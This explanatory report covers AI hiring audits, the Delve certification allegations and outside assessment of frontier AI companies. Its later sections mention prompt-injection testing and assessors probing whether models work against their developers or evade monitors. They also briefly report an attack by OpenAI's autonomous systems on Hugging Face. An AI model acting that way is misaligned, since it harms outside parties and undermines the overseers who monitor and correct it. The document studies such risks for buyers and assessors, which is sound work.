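The warehouse has contributed its data, so it may rely on the audit and publish the figure of 0.94. Yet a woman who applies there is half as likely as a man to pass the screening. The rule doesn't require the auditor to report the warehouse's figures separately, and the guidance allows employers to pool their data even if they hire for different kinds of jobs.

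*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing impact ratios for all the data combined from ratios for each position. The same problem can arise within a single company if its tool treats men and women alike for office jobs but not for driving jobs.

Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose an office selects half of its 1,000 applicants and a warehouse selects a tenth of its 1,000, and each selects men and women at the same rate. If 900 of the office's applicants are women and 900 of the warehouse's are men, the pooled selection rates are 46% for women and 14% for men, so the men's ratio is 0.30.

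Small employers still have good reason to pool their data. If a tool selects men and women at the same underlying rate of 50%, and 20 of each apply, chance alone will push the ratio of the lower group's selection rate to the higher group's below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With 200 of each, this falls to about 3%. An employer should therefore ask the auditor for the employer's own results by type of job, along with the number of applicants behind each ratio. If the numbers are small, it can combine several years of results before drawing conclusions.

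### How many employers comply

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city takes this to mean that the employer uses the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 30%, and a work sample and a recruiter's rating 35% each, the law doesn't apply, even though the score could easily decide who gets the job. If the score's weight rises to 40% and the others fall to 30% each, the employer needs an audit.

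Employers make this judgment themselves and don't have to publish their reasons. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

This freedom also affects which results the public sees. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer that expects a bad result can also give the score less weight or stop using the tool, and then it has nothing to publish. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

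The city has not done much to find out which explanation is right. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. These were only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate, but the gap suggests that the city's own reviews missed many potential violations.

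DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the recommendations.

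### Mobley v. Workday

Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm (2023) point out in *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law* that an audit doesn't protect an employer from discrimination claims. It has been less clear whether a rejected applicant can also sue the developer. The leading case on that question is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability who applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The main remaining claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

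Workday replied that it only supplied software. It compared itself to a company that teaches people to use Excel and is then sued over their accounts, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*. Before the hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked both sides whether anyone would be liable under Workday's reading of the law if a developer knew its tool deliberately excluded graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employer using it did not. The employer could say it didn't intend to exclude them, and the developer could say it was not the employer.

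In July 2024 she ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Federal discrimination law counts an employer's agent as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the screening and rejection of applicants to it. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that she wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the agent theory.

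The case grew in May 2025, when the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. In January 2026 Workday challenged a precedent the court had used to conclude that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. The court issued an order in March, but Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it changed little. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary sees the latest ruling, from June 2026, as further evidence that courts may not excuse developers just because someone else makes the final hiring decision. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

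The agent theory adds the developer as a defendant but doesn't remove the employer's liability. The employer chose the tool, set the job requirements and acted on the results, so arguing only that the software did the screening would be a weak defence. A New York bias audit would also be of little use against the age claim, since it doesn't have to cover age.

Applicants will probably get less help from the federal government in future cases. Chang cites an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order doesn't repeal the law, so applicants can still sue, and states and cities can still enforce their own rules.

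### Colorado's law, before and after

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. After a federal lawsuit and criticism from industry, the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, in areas including hiring, lending and housing.

The table compares the official summary of Colorado's old law, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), with the text of the new one, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

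| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developer and deployer | Dropped |
| Run a risk management programme | Deployer | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact | Deployer | Dropped |
| Review the system every year for discrimination | Deployer | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developer and deployer | Dropped |
| Give deployers information about the system | Developer | Kept |
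| Tell people about the system | Deployer | Kept |
| Let people correct their data and ask for human review | Deployer | Kept |

Under the 2026 law, the developer must tell the employer what the tool is for, which uses are harmful or inappropriate, what categories of data it was trained on, and what its known limitations are. It must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and notify the employer of material updates. These required disclosures don't expressly include bias test results. A developer would have trouble leaving a bias it had found out of the known limitations, but it would have none to report if it had never tested for bias.

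The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision and access to the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

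Colorado gives employers much less room than New York to decide that the law doesn't apply. Under rules the attorney general adopted in November 2026, the state presumes that a tool's score or ranking of an applicant influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before deciding. Staney (2026) explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that an employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the recruiter, such as what else she looked at and how much time she had. The employer that gave the score a weight of 30% would probably be covered in Colorado.

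In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called some of the requirements operationally infeasible. It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, but employers got about six weeks.

The 2026 law also sets how the developer and the employer share liability under the state's existing discrimination laws. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault because its tool marked down women, and the employer 30% at fault because it ignored complaints. The developer owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000, unless existing law makes one of them liable for the whole amount. A contract that makes the employer pay the developer's share is void, but either company can buy insurance.

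The developer is not liable under this part of the law if the employer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or advertised. This gives developers a reason to write a narrow statement of intended uses, so employers should read it before they buy.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these liability rules may lead companies to carry out the checks the legislature dropped. This is plausible for a large employer with good lawyers, but a small one may not think about discrimination claims until it receives one. The dropped annual review would have made it check sooner.

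### Can employers audit a supplier's tool?

Employers can fairly say they can't audit a supplier's model, because they don't see its training data or code and most have nobody who could evaluate either. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that employers depend on what the developer tells them when they choose a tool.

An employer can calculate an impact ratio without seeing the model. It needs to know how many people from each group applied and how many got through, and the calculation then takes an afternoon in a spreadsheet. For an employer with hundreds of applicants, this would easily pass Judge Hand's test of whether a precaution is worth the burden.

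The usual reply to employers, that only they hold the applicants' outcomes, is partly true. The employer knows whom it later interviewed and hired, and whether recruiters followed the tool's ranking. But a developer that hosts the software may know whom the tool selected, and in the city's example the developer collects such data from several employers.

The employer usually can't find the cause of a bad ratio. The warehouse's ratio of 0.50 could come from the model, from the warehouse's own instruction about gaps in work history, or from real differences in the applicants' qualifications. The warehouse could remove the instruction and run the same applications again. If the ratio rises to 0.95, the instruction was the problem. If it stays at 0.50, the developer needs to investigate and should warn its other customers if the model is the cause.

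A disparate-impact claim doesn't depend on what the employer knew, so the warehouse could lose such a case even if it had only seen the pooled figure of 0.94. Some employers may still prefer not to calculate the ratio, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a bad result in court. An employer that finds a bad ratio and does nothing is probably worse off than one that never looked.

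## Certificates sold to software suppliers, and the Delve reports

Most of the certificates that software suppliers show their business customers assess the company, usually how well it protects data. They don't measure what an AI product does, as bias audits and hospital trials do. Data protection still matters to buyers of AI, because a note-taker's developer may hold recordings of patients and a hiring tool's developer may hold thousands of CVs. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, once a supplier hands over its report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, a company that helps suppliers get these certificates, alleged that hundreds of the reports were fake.

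### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an accountant's opinion on a supplier's *controls*, which are routine safeguards such as closing an employee's account on the day she leaves. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and only licensed accounting firms can issue the reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that a report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Many suppliers choose only security. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over some months.

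ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, not the safety of any one model. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers, including their auditors' competence in AI. A certifier experienced in computer security may know little about training data, so a buyer should ask whether the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC-1 assesses the product more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it for AI agents, systems that take actions on their own. KPMG obtained certification for one of its agents, which interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise (KPMG, 2026). The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts and for *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certification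 "evidence of rigor" but said it doesn't eliminate risk.

If an agent passed all 900 tests in a random sample of its real work, its true failure rate would probably be below 0.33%. An agent with 10,000 conversations a month could therefore still fail in up to 33 of them. Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random, and they need only one that works.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
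| Subject | Controls over customers' data | Company's management of AI | Behaviour and safeguards of an AI agent |
| Who examines it | Licensed accounting firm | Certification body | Auditor accredited for AIUC-1 |
| How often | Usually every year | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Tests repeated every quarter |
| Could miss | Wrong answers from the AI | A bad product from a well-run company | Failures outside the tests |

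In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The combination makes sense, because an agent can behave well in tests while its developer leaves customers' data unprotected, or the other way round. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it includes quarterly retesting as risks change. She calls it a promising step but warns that better methods don't guarantee a credible result if the assessors lack expertise or independence. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in high standards for assessors, but her point is fair.

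### What a pass is worth

The value of a certificate depends on how many bad suppliers the certifier rejects. Suppose 1,000 suppliers apply, and 100 of them protect their customers' data poorly. A careful certifier fails 80% of those 100 and mistakenly fails 5% of the other 900.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Pass the careful certifier | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
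| Fail the careful certifier | 80 | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| Pass a certifier that passes everyone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A pass from the careful certifier cuts the buyer's risk from 10% to about 2.3%. If the certifier passes everyone, the risk stays at 10% and the certificate is useless, even though 90% of the suppliers that hold it are safe. Such a certifier is hard to recognise from experience, because a buyer with five of its certified suppliers has a 59% chance that all five are safe.

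The careful certifier fails one applicant in eight, so a perfect pass rate should worry a buyer, although it may only mean that suppliers fixed their problems before the examination started. SOC 2 auditors can also record *exceptions*, meaning controls that didn't work as described, without rejecting the supplier. A buyer could therefore ask the auditor what share of its reports contain exceptions.

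### The accusations against Delve

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which investors later valued at $300 million. Delve sold software that prepares companies for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 (a security standard) and privacy laws. It promised to finish this work in days instead of the usual months.

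In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred customers that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public. The email also called the reports fraudulent. One recipient, who works for a former customer and uses the name DeepDelver, then analysed the files with people from other customers. DeepDelver published the results in March 2026 in *Delve* (2026).

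DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, and another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, in 492. Press accounts usually describe the reports as nearly identical, which a search for a few sentences can't prove. But DeepDelver also alleges that customers supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that the rest came from a template.

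Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. This is a reasonable defence for part of a SOC 2 report, because the supplier writes the description of its own system and signs a statement that the description is accurate, and many companies get help with both.

The auditor's part is different, because the auditor must design the tests, run them and write the conclusions. DeepDelver alleges that drafts already contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the customers had described their systems. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number inside. If those drafts are genuine, templates don't explain them well, because an auditor can't know a test's result before knowing what to test.

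All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test how the supplier handled security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time. All of them also stated that the supplier had made no significant staff changes and had lost no customers during the period.

DeepDelver also alleges that the auditors were not independent, because Delve wrote the conclusions and the audit firms signed without checking. Accounting rules require an auditor to form its own opinion and prohibit anyone from both running the controls and attesting to them. Delve had presented these firms as American, but DeepDelver claims that they worked from India through US mailing addresses. If the American addresses were false, that would be a good reason to distrust whoever supplied them, though an Indian address doesn't indicate the quality of an audit.

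Delve denies the accusations. It first told customers that human error caused the leak, that the files were drafts, and that the leak did not affect the validity of their reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve later said that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that customers can choose their auditor. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the publication "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and Kaushik said it relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

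DeepDelver's evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. DeepDelver is anonymous and angry with Delve, but published the files, so anyone can repeat the word searches. The claim that drafts and final reports were the same is based on a few comparisons. The claim that auditors tested nothing is an inference, because an auditor could in principle do real tests and record them in stock phrases, though that would not explain why conclusions were written before the tests.

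DeepDelver also concedes at least one exception, in which another audit firm's report for the AI company Lovable contained tests and conclusions written for that company.

The customers were not entirely innocent either. DeepDelver's employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, along with ready-made minutes for a board meeting that never took place. The minutes had blanks for dates and action items, so they could have been an honest template for companies that did hold the meeting. When false answers about the employer's security then appeared in a buyer's questionnaire, the employer kept quiet because it wanted the deal.

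### What happened afterwards

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Several customers, including Lovable, announced they were moving to Delve's competitors. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, but a blog post is weak evidence of a lawsuit. The fraud allegations remain unproven.

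The accountants' institute said it would take action with respect to its members if the auditors involved had broken professional standards, had no licence or had not enrolled in *peer review*, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new advice to reviewers from May 2026. If reviewers see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may pick about five of a firm's SOC 2 engagements and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt its work to each client, the engagements don't meet the standards.

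This would very likely have caught reports like the ones DeepDelver describes. But firms have a peer review only once every three years, and Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* notes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A new firm that signs 30 reports a month could issue 540 before its first review, while truthfully telling buyers that it is enrolled.

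The institute has also proposed an update of the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Better criteria would help honest auditors but make little difference to audits by a firm that doesn't apply them.

### Could 259 suppliers all have had no incident?

If each supplier had an independent 5% chance of a security incident during its reporting period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be

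0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017,

or about two in a million.

The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. Many of these suppliers were small start-ups, and the reporting period was often only three months. If each had a 1% chance of an incident, the probability of 259 clean reports would rise to about 7%, which is unusual but far from proof of fraud. A company that monitors its systems poorly will also notice fewer incidents, so it could honestly report none.

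The statement about lost customers is harder to believe. Even if each supplier had a 90% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. Start-ups lose customers frequently and change staff even more often.

None of this would have helped a buyer with one report. It is normal for a single supplier to have no incidents in three months, and on the 5% assumption 19 out of 20 honest reports would also say there were none. Only someone with many reports could see the pattern, meaning the audit firm, the platform, a peer reviewer or, in this case, whoever found the spreadsheet.

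A buyer with several suppliers might still have noticed the wording. Terry O'Brien of the assessment firm Schellman described template reports in a Journal of Accountancy article published in February 2026, a month before the accusations became public. "You can compare any five of their reports," he said, and find them the same except for the logo. He didn't name Delve. A large company that keeps its suppliers' reports together could make this comparison in a few minutes, and the missing word would be hard to explain.

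### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is open-source software that companies use to connect their programs to AI models. In March 2026 malware hit the project. According to headlines collected by Toolradar, TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled LiteLLM's security compliance, and on 30 March that LiteLLM was dropping Delve. On 1 April TechCrunch reported that the company Mercor had suffered a cyberattack tied to the LiteLLM compromise.

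The attack is only weak evidence about whether LiteLLM's certificate was sound, though people naturally connected the two stories. A certificate's soundness depends on whether an auditor actually tested the controls, and companies with excellent auditors get attacked too. Suppose a supplier with a sound certificate has a 1% chance of such an attack in a year, and one with a worthless certificate has a 2% chance. A buyer who had thought the certificate equally likely to be sound or worthless should, after the attack, put the probability that it was worthless at 67%. The drafts with ready-made conclusions are much stronger evidence, and would be just as strong if nobody had attacked LiteLLM.

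Even a sound certificate might not have prevented the attack. A SOC 2 auditor might check that a second person approves every change to the software, usually by examining a sample. If a project made 500 changes during the audit period and one skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would have a 5% chance of including it. The audit also covers only a past period, and an attacker can steal a password the day after it ends.

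A real examination might still have made the attack less likely, for example by prompting the project to protect the accounts that publish new versions. But Jeff Brown of IANS says that a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". So even if its supplier has an excellent auditor, a company that depends on software like LiteLLM needs its own protections, such as testing each new version before installing it and limiting which passwords the software can reach.

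### What a buyer can check in an hour

A buyer should start with the full report, because a badge or a web page is easy to produce. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's customers could publish a page of green ticks before doing any work. Suppliers normally share the report under a confidentiality agreement. The table lists six checks on the report, with a judgment of whether each would have caught the faults DeepDelver alleges.

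| Check | What to look for | Would it have caught the alleged faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation or licence | For SOC 2, a state licence and a completed peer review; for ISO/IEC 42001, accreditation for that standard | Perhaps, if the firm was unaccredited or nobody had reviewed it |
| Named signatory | A firm that exists, whose licence number matches, and a qualified person who led the work | Yes for the mismatched licence number, if it survived into the final report |
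| Scope statement | The right company, product and subjects, with tests for each subject | Yes for one report that claimed five subjects but tested only security |
| Exclusions | Outside suppliers the auditor didn't examine, and controls it couldn't test | Partly; it would have shown the untested controls, but not that every report had them |
| Dates | A recent period, and a signature after the period ended | Only if the final report had an impossible date |
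| Confirmation from the issuer | The audit firm confirms that it issued this report | No, if the firm had really signed it |

The last row is the most troubling. Asking the auditor to confirm a report catches a supplier that forged it or changed a figure in it, but an auditor who signed without checking the report will still confirm the signature.

SOC2Auditors recommends confirming that the audit firm has an active licence from a state board, is enrolled in peer review, is not suspended and received a good result in its latest review. The review result is the most important of these, because a new firm can meet the other three conditions before anyone has examined its work. A buyer can still accept a new firm's report, but has less reason to trust it and should spend more time examining the supplier itself.

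The scope check takes about ten minutes and is probably the most useful of the six for honest reports as well. According to DeepDelver, one supplier said its report covered all five SOC 2 subjects, while the list of tests covered only security. A buyer who relied on that report for privacy would have had no evidence about it, and could have learned this by reading the headings.

Asking for the evidence behind the report would have worked better than any of these checks. DeepDelver writes that many buyers never opened the report, but some asked for penetration test results (in such a test, hired experts try to break in) or the latest risk assessment. The supplier had never had a penetration test, although its policies claimed one. It lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. The request takes a buyer five minutes, and a supplier that did the work only has to attach a file.

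The price would also have been a clue for the supplier. DeepDelver's employer was first offered SOC 2 for $15,000 but eventually paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, that would be only $30 an hour for the testers. The offer was unrealistically fast, easy and cheap, all things the Journal of Accountancy advises companies to check for.

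### When the supplier pays the auditor

The supplier normally chooses the SOC 2 auditor, pays the fee and wants a clean report. The same is true of audits of company accounts, where the arrangement works tolerably well because auditors can lose their licence and their reputation. It is also practical, because the supplier has to give the auditor access to its systems and one examination can serve all its buyers.

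Referrals make the incentive much worse. Suppose a platform sends an auditor 200 clients a year at $2,000 each. The auditor risks losing $2,000 a year if it gives one client an unfavorable report, but $400,000 a year if it gives enough of them to annoy the platform. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* argues that platforms should not choose the auditor. Although this advice suits Boulay, an accounting firm that competes for this work without depending on platforms, the figures above support it.

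Suppliers can also choose their auditors, and this can make certificates worthless even when most auditors are careful. Take the 1,000 suppliers again, and suppose that 200 go to an auditor that passes everyone and 800 go to the careful one. If unsafe suppliers are no more likely than others to choose the easy auditor, 4% of all certified suppliers are unsafe. But unsafe suppliers have a strong reason to choose it. If all 100 unsafe suppliers do, the careful auditor sees only safe suppliers and wrongly fails 40 of them. That leaves 960 certified suppliers, of which 100 (10.4%) are unsafe, so a buyer who can't tell the auditors apart would do slightly better by ignoring certificates.

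So the buyer needs to know who signed the certificate as well as whether the supplier passed. If it accepts certificates only from the careful auditor in this example, it avoids all 100 unsafe suppliers but also excludes 140 safe ones.

There is less agreement about who is most to blame when the system fails. Probo, which sells compliance services itself, argues in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) that the platforms "are not the main problem", because audit firms hold the licence and sign the report. It also accuses the bodies that supervise those firms of doing almost nothing. Its argument about the audit firms is close to Delve's defence that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. An auditor who signs untested conclusions is responsible for them, but that would not excuse a platform that had written them.

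Insurance could give certifiers a reason to be strict, because they would have to pay claims on the unsafe agents they passed. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC wants to insure AI agents as well as audit and certify them. Suppose it insured every agent it certified for $1 million, and every unsafe agent led to a claim for the full amount. The expected cost would be about $23,000 per agent with the careful certifier's results, compared with $100,000 if AIUC passed everyone.

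The incentive is weaker if other insurers carry the risk, if the policy excludes the most likely failures or if the certified company doesn't buy a policy. AIUC would also earn more by certifying more agents. A certificate is more credible if the company behind it would lose money when the agent fails, so a buyer can ask whether the agent is insured, who would pay a claim and what the policy excludes.

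## Outside assessment of the leading AI companies

A SOC 2 report doesn't cover the AI model inside a supplier's product, and the supplier often didn't build that model. Many AI products run on a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models, from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. These models have no widely accepted safety certificate. Their developers publish their own test results and arguments. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work inside the companies and publish some of their findings.

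### What a customer gets instead of a certificate

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer customer complaints and pay small refunds. The bank can read three kinds of documents about the model behind the agent.

A *system card* is a report that the developer publishes with a new model, giving the model's results on tests of useful abilities and dangerous behaviour. The bank might learn from it how often the model obeyed hostile instructions hidden in an email. That rate comes from the developer's tests, and emails from the bank's own customers may be harder for the model to handle safely.

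In a *risk report*, the developer argues that some danger is acceptably low. In its February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. A risk report resembles an NHS supplier's safety case, and it too is a self-declaration. The bank can conclude that the developer was willing to put its reasoning in writing, where critics can challenge it.

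Outside assessors can give the bank a second opinion on particular claims, provided they are competent and saw the right evidence. But they seldom have a published pass mark for the model, so the bank has to decide for itself whether a finding is good enough.

Much of this work also concerns dangers that have little to do with the bank's business, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety research. A model might show an assessor no sign of sabotage and still refund the wrong customers.

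### A conclusion the assessor accepted and evidence it didn't

The nonprofit METR tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report about automated research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse for the survey to be much evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer.

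METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A customer who reads that METR "agrees" with a developer should therefore check whether METR agrees with the developer's argument or only with the conclusion.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This became the main issue in the next report, in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to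 calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The wording of Anthropic's public Risk Report was consistent with the company's best estimate but sounded more certain than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Customers could not have worked this out from the public report.

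### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the companies commit to controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

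These four layers divide the work sensibly. The company's own monitors might catch an engineer who switches off a safeguard by mistake, while an outside auditor has a better chance of noticing that the monitors are weak. The board can then order changes that would delay a profitable product.

But the accord gives the companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic says it pledged to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", and an evaluator, unlike an auditor, may measure something without giving a verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made arrangements that differ considerably in how much outsiders can see, although OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the accord.

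Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since the agreement includes outside audits, but the companies choose their auditors. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a bank that relied on the accord would have no obvious way to enforce it.

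### What the assessors may see and publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

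Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access. OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of the five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
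| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A few models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Redaction by the company | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Power to block or delay | No veto | Can request a delay | Can request a delay; no results on internal-only models |
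| What the assessor may disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor in advance, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards, and sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developer, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

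A fixed scope is efficient when assessors already know what to look for, but employee-like access is more useful when they don't, because they can follow up a surprising result without negotiating first. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

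It is also harder for assessors to talk to staff at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to do so, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could easily discourage employees from reporting a problem that a manager has ignored. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

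Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo might be able to establish this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep a true and important statement out of the report because OpenAI will not confirm it and Apollo cannot verify it independently.

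Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can publish results only about released models. This restriction matters less to the bank, which will use a released model, than to anyone worried about what happens inside OpenAI. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company should see them.

### Redactions grow with access

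A company's right to redact an assessment matters more as assessors see more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could still veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review was brief and relied only on the internal version of the report.

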